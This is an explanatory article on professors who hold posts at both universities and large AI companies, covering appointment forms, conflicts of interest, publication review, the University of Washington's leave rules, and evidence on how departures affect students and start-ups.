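# Academics Employed by Large AI Companies: Dual Appointments, Publication and Conflicts of Interest

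## What a dual appointment is and whom the researcher answers to

A dual appointment is an arrangement in which one person works for a university and a company at the same time, with the working week formally divided between them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the practice took its current form in the early 2010s, when Google, Facebook and other technology companies began hiring machine learning professors and letting them keep their university posts. People who hold both jobs teach, supervise doctoral students and publish openly, under one employer's name or both. They also receive a salary, and often shares, from a company that sells the kind of system they study. Defenders say the practice keeps good teachers on campus and gives academics computing power and data they would otherwise lack. Critics say that nobody can serve two employers equally well, and that readers of the resulting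 papers cannot tell which employer had final say over the content.

Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, also works at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. She works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), she said explicitly when she joined that she needed the data, computing power and budget for safety research on the most advanced models.

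Universities are short of all of those. A university can offer a professor tenure (a permanent post that protects the holder's choice of subject), doctoral students, and a name that readers associate with independence. It pays for teaching and supervision, and also expects a share of the department's committee work. It controls promotion and sets the rules on outside jobs. A company like Google pays for research time, usually at a much higher rate, and supplies the models and the machines. It controls who may use them and what its staff may publish about them, and it expects work that is of some use to it.

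The researcher has two managers, and somebody has to write down which of them prevails on what. UIDP (2020), an organisation in which universities and companies work out how to collaborate, lists what a joint employment agreement has to cover, including pay, benefits, travel, tenure, performance reviews, the division of effort, the use of data and the ability to publish. Patel, Rexford and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, interviewed senior people in universities, companies and government, and found that university faculty codes were often at odds with company employment contracts, above all on disclosure. Harvard Medical School, for instance, requires its faculty to disclose every outside job, paid or unpaid, while a company contract may require the same person to keep what the job involves confidential.

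### The forms of the tie, from weakest to strongest

Consulting is the oldest and loosest form. The professor keeps a full-time university post and does paid work for a company about one day a week, and perhaps over the summer. UIDP's *Outside Activity* gives the usual advice, which is to write a clear statement of work so that the project stays within its scope and does not overlap with the professor's university duties.

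A visiting researcher works at the company for a fixed period, typically a summer or a sabbatical of one or two semesters. *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (Hall, Jain and Sarkar, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for people at the start of their careers, called "deferred hires", in which a new faculty member spends a year in industry before taking up the university job.

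A dual appointment is a structured, recurring role in which a faculty member formally divides time between a university and a company, in proportions such as 80/20 or 50/50. This definition, which most people in the field would accept, appeared in the Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025). The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents North American computing departments and some industrial laboratories. Some people use "80/20" to mean four days on campus and one at the company, while others use it to mean the reverse, which is a very different job.

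Industry leave is a period, often up to two years, in which a professor works for the company and keeps the right to return. Many universities cap extended leaves at two or three years, as Patel and colleagues reported, and companies that want a professor to start a laboratory or build up a research area find this too short. Some departments have responded by permanently reducing the professor's university hours or by offering posts with no tenure and no end date. In a full departure, the professor resigns from the university and works only for the company.

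The table sets out the usual answers for each form. Individual contracts differ, sometimes a good deal.

| Form | Who pays | Who usually owns the results | Who can delay a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting, about one day a week | The university pays a full salary and the company adds a fee | The company owns what the consulting contract covers | The company, if the paper draws on its confidential material |
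| Visiting researcher | The company, though a university may go on paying during a sabbatical | The company, for work from the visit | The company, for work from the visit |
| Dual appointment, 50/50 or 80/20 | Each employer pays for its share of the week | Whoever the agreement names; commonly the company for work on company time | The company, for anything that involves its staff, models or data |
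| Industry leave | The company; the university salary normally stops | The company | The company |
| Full departure | The company | The company | The company |

Only the dual appointment leaves doubt about ownership, since the same person may work on the same problem for both the company and the university. Patel and colleagues found several ways to handle this. Under one, the company automatically receives a free, non-exclusive licence to whatever the professor produces at the university. Some professors instead divide their research by topic, with certain topics belonging to the company. Others put everything in the public domain. Some agreements also give a company "first rights" to what comes out of the professor's academic laboratory, which affects doctoral students who never signed a contract with the company. Patel and colleagues wanted departments to tell students about this before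 they join.

The last column simplifies what happens in practice. If a professor's students did nine-tenths of a project on campus and the rest depends on an experiment with a company's private model, the company can hold up the entire paper unless the authors take the experiment out. A small share of time can also bring the full set of obligations. Patel and colleagues found professors who worked for a company only one day a week but had signed employee contracts, with clauses on non-disclosure and on work for competitors. The percentage of time in the job description is therefore a poor guide to how much say the company has.

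### Conflict of interest, conflict of commitment and some working terms

People on both sides of the debate do not always mean the same thing by "conflict of interest". *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of company ties in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language), takes its definition from Michael Davis and Andrew Stark's book *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001). Under this definition, a person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on somebody else's behalf and they have a special interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. "Interest" is deliberately defined broadly, as "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion, or other feature of a situation" that would make the person a less reliable judge than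 usual. It therefore includes a salary, affection for colleagues, and the hope of keeping access to a model.

A person can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. A judge whose brother is the defendant has one even if she would have ruled with perfect fairness, and pointing it out does not accuse her of anything. Bosten and Kleinberg make the same distinction for researchers, and say that any academic who also holds a company affiliation has conflicts of interest by definition.

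The Davis and Stark definition applies to a particular judgment in a particular situation, so a company affiliation is not always a conflict of interest. A professor on Google's payroll has a conflict when refereeing a paper about a rival company's model, but not when refereeing one about a theorem with no bearing on Google's business. Bosten and Kleinberg call their own measure literal and strict, and accept that others are plausible. The affiliation is better understood as a sign that conflicts are likely to arise. Patel and colleagues find them in the professor's choice of research topic, the direction of students' work, the assessment of papers from competing companies, and public talks in which the audience cannot tell whether the professor is speaking for the company or the university.

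A conflict of commitment arises when two employers compete for a researcher's time and attention, whereas a conflict of interest could affect the researcher's judgment. A professor whose judgment is sound may still be at the company when a student needs help. At the University of Washington, where many computer scientists hold company posts, administrators told UIDP that questions about conflicts of commitment come up more often than disputes about intellectual property. A department can resolve a conflict of commitment with a timetable and a second adviser, but neither measure addresses a conflict of interest.

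Pre-publication review is a company's internal check of a paper before its authors may release it. The reviewers look for trade secrets and inventions the company may want to patent, and the company can tell them to look for other things. Universities have no real counterpart, so a professor with no outside ties submits a paper when she thinks it is ready.

These conflicts are especially acute in two kinds of research, interpretability and evaluation. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, meaning the billions of numbers, or weights, that make up the model and the patterns of activity that arise as it runs. Companies generally keep the weights of their best models secret, so anyone who wants to do interpretability research on such a model needs the company's permission, and a job there is the surest way to get it. An evaluation is a structured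 test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user write malicious software. Access is less of an obstacle here, because outsiders can often run evaluations through a model's public interface. But an evaluation produces something like a grade, and the company that sells the model has an interest in the result.

### How dual affiliation spread

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor and a pioneer of neural networks, spent the summer of 2012 at Google. In March 2013 Google bought the small company he had founded with two of his students, and he began to divide his time between Google and the university. That December Facebook put Yann LeCun in charge of its new AI laboratory, and he remained a professor at New York University.

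*The Future of Computing Research* (2016), a report on collaboration between industry and universities, noted that part-time leaves for faculty were often hard to arrange under standard university practice, or against the rules, and called it imperative that this change. Many professors left altogether. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a count by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that universities in North America lost 211 AI professors from 2004 to 2018, 149 to jobs in industry and 62 to their own start-ups.

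By 2018 Facebook was promoting an alternative it called dual affiliation, in which professors split their time between its laboratories and their universities. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* reports that LeCun, by then the company's chief AI scientist, spent 80% of his time at Facebook. The company had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles, and said that it avoided taking too many from any one department. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who joined that year, spent most of his time at Facebook and continued to advise his Berkeley students. Three computer scientists, including Malik's Berkeley colleague Ben Recht, attacked dual affiliation in a blog post. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, suggested a compromise in which professors would split their time 50-50 instead of 80-20.

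A year later, Patel and colleagues described much the same shift across computing as a whole. Academics had normally spent one day a week at a company, but appointments were now often split half and half or left only one day for the university, and in some cases they had no end date. Patel and colleagues based this account on conversations. They said they had no detailed objective measures and asked for somebody to collect them.

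By 2025 dual appointments had become an ordinary part of university administration. Hall and colleagues reported from a workshop of university and company representatives that many universities now offered them, along with matching part-time posts at companies. The Computing Research Association published a guide to their best practices and pitfalls by Ron Brachman, Eve Schooler and Helen Wright, based on community surveys and more than 20 long interviews. In announcing the guide, the association called such posts "increasingly common and significantly more complex". One recommendation was to restrict them to tenured faculty, presumably because junior professors still have to win promotion and would find it hardest to answer to two employers. In nine years the advice to universities had moved from permitting part-time company work to managing it. It is still unclear how many professors hold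 such posts, and the claim that they are spreading is based on what administrators and professors have seen at their own institutions.

### Part-time posts and full-time offers in 2026

Some professors think part-time appointments are already in decline, at least at the companies that build the largest models. In *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, an article for Fortune, Sternlicht (2025) wrote that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the top laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR (which LeCun had founded at Facebook), let established academics keep a university post at least part-time. Anasse Bari, a professor of computer science at New York University, told her that the practice had declined because companies were now offering millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. Other professors she spoke to saw no change.

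Sternlicht's interviewees came from four universities, which is too few to settle the matter. Bari's impression does not necessarily contradict the CRA's. The CRA described the whole of computing, where a professor of databases may spend two days a week at any of many companies. Bari meant a handful of AI laboratories competing fiercely for staff. Dual posts could well be spreading across computing while becoming rarer at those laboratories.

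The pay figures support Bari's explanation, since companies that pay researchers so much have good reason to want them full time. According to 爱范儿, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. It found that annual earnings for the best-paid 1% in companies had risen from $595,000 to $1.94 million, while earnings for the same tier in universities had risen from $301,000 to $392,000.

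Many of the professors who moved in 2026 did so on leave. Chad Jones, a Stanford growth economist, joined Anthropic's research institute at the end of June on leave from the university, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). The same article reports that Jelani Nelson, who headed computer science at Berkeley, and the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek joined Anthropic within a few months of Jones. In September Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing faculty to AI companies. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) named Jones and Andrew Hall as two of her professors who would be away this year. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Several of these people are economists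 who study what AI will do to work and growth, so the question of whom a researcher answers to now arises well outside computer science.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell what kind of tie a professor has to a company. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* relays a list of the year's moves compiled by the technology publication The Information. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March, on academic leave. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in July, and it was not clear whether he would keep teaching or take full leave. The difference matters to readers of Koyejo's next paper because he would still work for Stanford if he kept teaching, but on full leave he would work only for Meta, whichever affiliation the paper listed.

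The right to return also matters less if few people use it. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who have gone to AI companies on leave to stay there, 张 reported. He said that after working with a company's resources he would find it very hard to come back and do research with poorly equipped graduate students. The working paper that 爱范儿 described partly supports his view, since about 70% of the researchers who changed jobs were still in companies five years later. That figure covers everyone who moved, though, and people with a tenured post to return to may behave differently. Researchers who leave for good publish 65% fewer papers a year on average, and their patenting rises more than sixfold, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, another summary of research on AI careers.

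A rough count by The Atlantic in 2026 found more than 80 current or former professors at just four leading AI companies. The count includes both people who resigned years ago and people who still have an office on campus. The number is small relative to the whole of academic computing. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* data for 2025, which cover 109 departments and similar units, moves to industry made up 7.5% of all faculty losses, far behind retirement (39%) and moves to other academic posts (38%). But those figures predate the departures of 2026, and they cover every branch of computing, including many that don't interest AI companies. They probably also miss most of the people described here, because professors who are on leave or come in one day a week have not left their universities.

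## The case for holding both posts

Defenders of dual appointments argue that a company post improves a professor's research and teaching, and that a university that forbids such posts will often lose the professor. Yann LeCun made part of this case in 2018, when critics were accusing Facebook of draining universities of their best AI researchers. He told reporters that Facebook took only one or two people from each university, hired few of them full time, and was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property, such as patents and code), according to GeekWire. Facebook was also giving the universities millions of dollars, which the company said would let professors spend their time on research and students instead of raising money.

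Facebook put its laboratories near the universities where it was recruiting because some professors did not want to move to California. Jessica Hodgins was to lead the new Pittsburgh laboratory while working part time at Carnegie Mellon University in the same city, according to Fortune (2018). LeCun had made a similar arrangement in New York. When he took the Facebook job, he told the NYU Center for Data Science that he would continue teaching and keep his laboratory and students, though the laboratory would probably work more on principles and less on applications.

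LeCun's limit of one or two people per university applied only to Facebook, and other companies were recruiting from the same departments. The *10-Year Self-Study* (2022), which the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science wrote for outside reviewers, lists six employers with which its professors had long-term part-time arrangements: Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, NVIDIA and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. By January 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track professors (those who have tenure or can earn it), or about a quarter, held joint posts, according to UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024). This could happen even if every company kept to a limit like Facebook's, so a department that wants to cap the total has to set its own limit.

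### What professors and students gain

Computing power is the most concrete benefit. Patel and colleagues gave the example of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Training such a model took hundreds of days on the most powerful chips available, and a single run on rented machines cost tens of thousands of dollars. Few academics, if any, could work at that scale without a company's help, and the leading models have since become much larger. Hall and colleagues reported that, according to workshop participants, cloud computing for teaching even one course could cost more than $100,000.

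Money to rent machines would solve only part of the problem. In its leave policy, the Allen School also lists large collections of web data and teams of researchers and software engineers among the reasons professors go to companies. Research grants rarely pay for a standing team of engineers. Academics also spend a great deal of time applying for grants, and Axios noted that researchers in company laboratories spend less.

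Companies can share some of this with academics they do not employ. By 2018, for instance, LinkedIn was offering them some of its data. But a company is much less likely to provide access to an unreleased model, or help from its engineers, to someone who has not signed a contract. The access argument is therefore strongest for work such as interpretability research on secret weights, and weak for work on public data or small models.

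Students also gain, on this view, because their professor knows which problems companies are stuck on. Patel and colleagues found that companies often faced important technical problems that professors had not heard of. A normal internship lasts three months, which is short for a research project, but a professor who also works at the company can arrange something longer. Luke Zettlemoyer, an Allen School professor, led a Facebook AI laboratory in Seattle. The school credits his post with making possible a programme in which Meta (formerly Facebook) funds doctoral students for a year or two and provides a second adviser. It also credits Siddhartha Srinivasa's job at Amazon with leading to a joint research centre.

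It is harder to show that dual appointments generally bring universities and companies together. Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018) describes a study of 7,773 European researchers, in which those who also worked for a company were less likely than others to have partners outside academia. The data go back to 2011, before AI companies were hiring many professors, and researchers a company already employs may feel no need for a formal partnership. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from the Seattle examples, which a school chose to illustrate its success.

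### Half a professor or none

Ed Lazowska, a senior professor at the Allen School, defended dual appointments to UIDP as a way to retain faculty: "Having half a faculty member is better than having zero." He also criticized the hiring that made them necessary, telling Axios in 2018 that the rush for professors was a tragedy of the commons, since companies were hiring away the people who train the next generation of AI experts and would suffer for it themselves.

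Whether a university keeps more of a professor's time by granting half-time leave depends on the chance, *p*, that she would resign if refused. If the university grants the leave, it keeps half of her time for certain. If it refuses, it keeps all of her time with probability 1 − *p* and none with probability *p*, an average of 1 − *p*. Granting the leave is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than one half. More generally, the chance of resignation has to be greater than the share of time she wants to spend away. Leave for a third of her time is fairly easy to justify, but for an 80% leave the university would have to be more than 80% sure that she would otherwise resign.

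This arithmetic leaves out the replacement a department can hire with the salary freed by a resignation. If the new professor is worth even half as much to the department as the one who left, granting half-time leave is never better than risking the resignation, however likely it is. But setting up a new professor is expensive (the Allen School put the cost at about $750,000), and a well-connected professor who is present half the week may bring in more than half of what she used to.

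The Allen School had an unusual reason to think it would struggle to replace a professor who left. The state of Washington was paying it to grow, and it could not hire fast enough to use the money. The number of degrees it awarded per tenure-track professor rose from 6.7 in 2015–16 to 10.0 in 2021–22. Because the school already had unspent salary money, another resignation would not have helped it hire anyone sooner. Its leave policy justifies long leaves on the ground that the school had no immediate financial need to recover the salaries of absent professors. A department of fixed size with many good applicants should be more cautious about using Lazowska's argument.

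Nobody appears to have measured how many professors would leave if they were refused permission to hold both posts. Some who take half-time leave would surely have stayed full time without that option, so the university loses half their working time and gains nothing in retention. Anasse Bari of New York University observed that AI laboratories now pay for a full-time commitment. Even a generous part-time policy cannot keep a professor whose new employer won't accept part-time work.

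### Twelve years under the Washington rules

The University of Washington ordinarily limits unpaid leave to two years in a row. The Allen School negotiated an exception, with terms that depend on how much time a professor spends away.

| Share of time on leave | Time limit | Main university duties | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | None, with yearly approval | Two courses a year; two-thirds of working time on campus | Does not apply |
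| 34–50% | Six years: the ordinary two plus four more | One and a half courses a year; a proportionate share of committee work | Return, cut the leave to 33%, or permanently give up as much as half the post |
| 51% or more | Four years: the ordinary two plus two more | Co-advising students, meeting them in person, helping to hire in one's own field | Cut the leave or resign |

UIDP's summary gives the limit for half-time leave as four years, which counts only the years that the exception adds.

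A hypothetical computer vision researcher joins the school as an associate professor. For her first three years she works there full time and may consult for a company at most one day a week. In the third year a company offers her a half-time job running a small laboratory in Seattle. To take leave for the job, she has to tell the school's director by 15 March and hand in her paperwork a month later. If she is late, the school automatically refuses the leave.

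She has to explain in writing how much time she will spend on campus and why the university will remain her main commitment in the long run. She lists the courses and committees she will keep, and submits a plan for managing conflicts of interest and an agreement covering patents and copyright. For each doctoral student and postdoctoral researcher in her group, she states how often they will meet and where the funding will come from. The school expects her to be available to each of them every week, and to arrange a second adviser if she can't be. The director, the dean of engineering and the provost (the university's chief academic officer) all have to approve.

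In years four and five she is on half-time leave under the ordinary rules. She teaches two courses one year and one the next. University of Washington rules generally require professors on partial leave to reduce each part of the job in proportion, so she cannot drop her committees and keep only the research. Her full-time colleagues get first pick of advanced graduate courses and priority for endowed chairs. Every six months the school checks in with her students, and its graduate coordinator can recommend a co-adviser.

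Years six to nine fall under the school's exception. She still reapplies every spring, but must now also show that the arrangement benefits the university. The school reviews her research output, her teaching and her students' progress. It can also turn her down if too many of her colleagues are away.

At the end of year nine she has used up her six years. She can return full time, but would have to stay for three years in a row before starting another period of half-time leave. She can cut her company work to a third of her time and continue with no fixed time limit. Or she can permanently give up half of her university post and keep both jobs.

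Suppose the professor gives up half her post, and in year twelve the company closes her laboratory. She has no right to her old job. Her colleagues would have to review her work and vote, the school would need the money and a place in its hiring plan, and the director and the dean would have to agree. They could refuse without giving a reason. Most of the risk in the arrangement therefore falls on the professor once the leave runs out.

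Dieter Fox, a robotics professor at the school, has actually taken a similar route. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, approached him in 2017 about starting a robotics laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they eventually agreed on Seattle. Fox took 80% leave for two years, then reduced it to 50%. By 2022 he was in his third year at 50% and could take one more, and the laboratory, next to the campus, had 20 researchers with doctorates. If the university had enforced its usual two-year limit, he would have had to choose between the two posts in about 2019.

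### How well the rules have worked

Lazowska told UIDP that the school had "had no significant problems with any of these situations". He helped to run the school and, according to his University of Washington biography, is also a board member or technical adviser at a number of technology companies and other organisations. But two years earlier, the school had written in its self-study that the large number of professors on leave was "the greatest issue that has affected graduate student success" over the previous decade. Some students had received too little advice, and professors had occasionally had conflicts of interest with the students they advised. The problem was worst in AI and neighbouring fields, where companies were hiring most.

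The self-study deserves more weight on this point because the school was trying to impress its reviewers, so it had reason to play the problem down. It was also describing what had happened to students, while Lazowska may have meant that no individual arrangement had failed. But the complaint covers professors who were away full time or at their own start-ups as well as those with part-time company jobs, and it predates some of the rules, so it does not show that half-time leave under the current safeguards harms students. Still, it suggests that the safeguards were dealing with a real problem, which the school did not think it had solved.

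The school's director, Balazinska (2022), also acknowledged "the risks inherent in partial leaves" in *Allen School Response to 2022 Program Review Report*, and described the school as experimenting. It was adjusting its annual reviews every year and was still, in the words of the self-study, "struggling" to keep professors on partial leave involved in the wider work of the school. A second adviser can make sure that a student gets a weekly meeting, but nobody has found a way to replace a professor who attends seminars and talks to other people's students.

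### The advice to other universities

The Computing Research Association has tried to turn experience with dual appointments into general guidance. Its 2025 guide recommends that universities and companies put expectations in writing, have clear policies on workload and conflicts of interest, and review each arrangement regularly.

The Allen School already did most of this, but it does not follow the guide's advice to restrict such posts to tenured faculty. It lets assistant professors, who do not yet have tenure, take leave of up to a third of their time, except in the year the university decides on their tenure.

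The guide's list of pitfalls includes neglecting students, confusion over who owns the results, and underestimating how hard it is to work in two different cultures. The guide also warns universities against failing to support professors who want to return to full-time duties. The Washington rules seem weak on this point, at least for a professor who has given up half a post. But a department cannot keep half a salary free indefinitely in case the professor wants to return, and it is hard to see how any rule could satisfy both the professor and the department.

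The survey behind this advice, *CRA-Industry Dual Appointment Community Survey* (Wright, 2024), was open to anyone. It invited the computing community to spend up to 15 minutes describing the arrangements, benefits and concerns they knew of. People with a dual post, or a grievance about one, were presumably the most likely to reply. A survey like this is a good way to collect a list of problems, but it cannot show how often they occur or whether universities that follow the advice do better.

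### Freedom to publish

When the association announced the guide, the practices and pitfalls it listed did not include publication. The Washington safeguards also have little to do with publication. According to Balazinska, the annual review of partial leaves concentrates on teaching, advising, funding for graduate students, committee work and physical presence. The leave policy adds research output, but reviewers can count only published papers. If the company had blocked a paper, they would notice at most that fewer papers had come out that year.

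The university protects its ownership of inventions much more carefully. *Aligning your UW role with your startup founder role*, a guide from UW CoMotion, the university's office for commercialising research, explains that approval for outside work includes a patent assignment because company contracts are often broad enough to cover university inventions by accident. The office also supplies a paragraph for professors to put in their outside contracts. The guide is for start-up founders, but the approval process covers outside work in general.

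Defenders of dual appointments have relied mainly on the companies for evidence that researchers are free to publish. Jitendra Malik, the Berkeley professor, told Axios in 2018 that researchers at Facebook set their own agendas and that the company did not stop them from publishing results that reflected poorly on it. He spoke from direct experience, but he had joined only that year, and the article gives no example of such a paper. LeCun likewise told reporters that Facebook had no interest in stopping others from using its technology.

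LeCun later told The Next Web (2020) that a company would behave this way because scientists care most about their influence on other scientists, and the best of them will not join a company that forbids them to talk about their work. He was not worried about rivals copying that work, because Facebook could put a new technique into its own services more easily than rivals could use it to compete.

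This plausibly explains why Facebook published so much, and it makes Malik's statement easier to believe. But both reasons are commercial and could lapse. A company might find that good researchers will accept secrecy for enough money, or that a rival can use its results after all. It could then tighten its rules without breaking any promise to the university, and the professor's leave would still meet every requirement at Washington. The conflict-of-interest plan is the obvious place to address this, since every applicant for leave must already write one, but the school's policy does not require the plan to cover the company's power to delay or block a paper.

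## The case against holding both posts

Critics of dual appointments make three complaints. One is that a professor with two employers will neglect students and shift towards the research the company wants. Another is that companies are taking so many professors that departments can no longer train the next generation. The last is that a field dependent on companies for money, data and machines will run short of people willing to criticise those companies. The complaints often appear together, but a remedy for one can make another worse. Letting a professor work half time at Google, for example, keeps her in the department but gives her a reason not to offend Google.

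### Two masters

In 2018, Ben Recht and two colleagues wrote "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", a blog post against dual affiliation. The title echoes a line in the Gospel of Matthew about serving God and money. According to Axios, they argued that the arrangement harmed students and held back research and innovation.

Dual appointments harm students mostly by reducing the time professors have for them. A professor who spends 80% of her time at a company has one day a week for the university. If she meets each of her six doctoral students for an hour and gives a lecture, that day is nearly full. A student whose experiment fails on Monday may have to wait until Friday to ask why. The Allen School has admitted that some of its students received too little advice, which suggests that the worry is justified.

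Students can also end up working on a company's problems instead of their own. A discussion at Princeton University about working with companies included the case of a graduate student who had to spend a year at a company without knowing in advance what the project would be. Google had offered to advise Princeton's doctoral students as well as fund research, reasoning that the department could then admit more of them. A speaker at the discussion thought this went too far and that every student should have an adviser from Princeton.

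The harm to research is harder to see. Oren Etzioni told Axios that people in a company laboratory do research but are "also accountable to the corporation". Simon DeDeo, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, said an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people use its product for longer when they post sad things. A professor could move from the first question to the second without being ordered to. If she spends four days a week with colleagues who are working on the company's question, and the company has the data to answer it, she may well come to find it more interesting. Even if each of her papers is sound, a reader can't know which papers she would otherwise have written.

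Etzioni's proposed 50-50 split would give the professor two and a half days on campus instead of one. This would help students a good deal and be a good remedy for the conflict of commitment. It would do much less about the conflict of interest, because the company laboratory would still be accountable to the company however many days the professor spent there.

In an announcement by Facebook (2018), LeCun answered the critics by comparing academics who hold both posts to the many professors of medicine, law and business who also practise. He listed colleagues who divided their time between the company and universities including McGill, Georgia Tech and Tel Aviv, and said they continued to teach, advise students and publish regularly.

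The comparison with surgeons works fairly well for teaching. Medical students learn from surgeons who spend much of the week operating, and would probably learn less from surgeons who had stopped. It works less well for research, because a surgeon's hospital does not usually sell the technique she is studying. A closer match is a professor of pharmacology employed by a drug company. Medical researchers have learned to be wary of such ties because sponsored studies favour the sponsor's product more often than independent studies do.

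Some evidence also counts against the claim that company ties hold research back. Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili (2018), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, compared academic scientists who had collaborated with industry with similar scientists who had not. The collaborators later published more papers on the same line of research and produced fewer patents. Bikard and his co-authors suggest that the partners divided the work, with the academics pursuing the scientific openings and the companies the commercial ones. But these academics were not necessarily employed by the companies they worked with. Someone with a dual appointment may be responsible for both the scientific and the commercial work, and the benefit of dividing it could disappear.

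People who hold both posts mostly say they feel free. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London and a researcher at DeepMind, had worried before joining about whether he could still speak freely to the press. Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, reports that his verdict after a year was "so far, so good". DeepMind's spokeswoman said the company did not influence whom such researchers worked with outside it, but she did not answer questions about restrictions on what they could publish.

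Shanahan also said that the post attracted him mainly because he could do research full time "without the drain of other academic duties". Many professors understandably want the same. But those duties include work with students, so Shanahan was attracted by something close to what Recht objects to in such jobs. Shanahan denied that a joint appointment put him in a different position from any other employee of any organisation. Recht could agree, because his complaint is that the professor has become a company employee.

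Some institutions have acted on the complaint. The Max Planck Society, which runs Germany's network of basic research institutes, does not allow joint appointments. Its president, Martin Stratmann, told Matthews that the society wanted to define its own rules and had its own ethics councils. An organisation that can offer researchers a well-funded full-time post will find such a ban easier to maintain than a university department short of computing power.

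Princeton allowed professors to hold company posts under certain conditions. The post had to be fairly close to campus and devoted to open research, and it had to bring the university something in return, such as data for its students. It lasted at most three years, and the university would renew it only if the professor was still active in the department. These conditions deal with absence and secrecy about as well as a university can, but they can't do much about a gradual change in a professor's interests, which she may not notice herself.

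### Emptier departments

Even a professor who divides her time conscientiously has less of it for the university, and the lost time adds up across a department. In *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You*, published by Bloomberg Opinion in January 2019, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Ariel Procaccia counted the University of Washington's professors in robotics, machine learning and natural language processing. He found that eight of the 11 with tenure were on leave or spending at least half their time elsewhere. Their other employers were mostly technology companies, along with the hedge fund D.E. Shaw.

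Procaccia made the count himself, and it combines people who had left entirely with people who were still there half the week. He also conceded that including the Allen Institute among the employers was somewhat unfair. Even so, the count shows that an average for a whole school can mislead. Five years later, about a quarter of the Allen School's tenure-track professors held joint posts, which a department could probably manage if they were spread evenly. But in 2019, most of the possible advisers for a student who wanted to work on robotics were away at least half the time.

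Like Lazowska, Procaccia thought the companies were harming themselves. Many of the advances they were selling had started as doctoral students' research. One was AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Companies then hired most of the students. In the United States, the share of new computer science PhDs who went into industry rose from 33% in 2003 to 70% in 2023, according to Boudou, an economist who studies how companies hire scientists. Employing professors can speed this up, since working with professors makes it easier to recruit their students, as Fortune (2018) noted of Facebook.

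But Procaccia thought the most sustainable arrangement was a dual appointment in which a professor split her time between a university and a company while carrying out her usual academic duties, ideally with the company paying for some of her research and students. He cited Facebook's AI laboratories under LeCun as a good example. Recht was also alarmed by what companies were doing to computer science departments, but he and Procaccia took opposite views of Facebook's programme within a few months of each other.

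*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) is the best attempt to measure the damage. It uses the LinkedIn profiles of 4,086 tenured and tenure-track AI professors to count 211 departures to companies and start-ups between 2004 and 2018. The yearly number rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. The professors who moved in 2018 were also unusually influential, accounting on average for about 19% of all citations to AI professors at the universities they left.

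Gofman and Jin then asked what happened to students. They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI start-ups, and estimated an equation of this form:

ln(1 + *F*) = year effect + university effect + β*D* + φ*R* + error

*F* is the number of future founders who graduated from a university in a given year. *D* is the average share of its AI professors who left each year over an earlier period, and *R* is the ranking of its computer science department. The university effect removes lasting differences, such as Stanford's closeness to Silicon Valley, and the year effect removes changes that affected every university. A negative β therefore means that a university produced fewer founders than usual after an unusually large share of its AI professors had left.

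In the study, when the share of tenured professors leaving four to six years before students graduated rose by one standard deviation, the number of student founders fell by nearly 5%. The start-ups that students did found raised about 20% less early money, or $1.66 million less. A standard deviation is small here because most universities lost nobody in most years. In an AI group of seven, the average size, one tenured departure is about four standard deviations. If the relationship holds at that scale, one departure would mean roughly a sixth fewer founders.

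Companies do not choose professors at random, so something else might have driven both the departures and the fall in start-ups. Gofman and Jin considered a slump in the local economy and a decline in the whole university, but either should also have reduced other software start-ups, and they found no such effect. Good students did not seem to be avoiding the affected universities either, since just as many winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships enrolled. The effect was largest for leading departments and for professors of deep learning, the neural-network method behind most recent progress in AI. It was weaker when the professor left during the students' time at the university, presumably because they had already learned something from her. Gofman and Jin concluded that students founded fewer start-ups because they had learned less about AI. The evidence is indirect, but the pattern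 is hard to explain otherwise.

The study's implications for dual appointments are much less clear. Of the 211 professors often described as lost to universities, 141 gave up their academic posts and 70 kept a university affiliation while they worked for a company or ran a start-up. The main analysis counts each professor equally, whether or not they resigned. The effect of a dual appointment could therefore be as large as the average effect, or it could be close to zero, with resignations causing almost all the damage.

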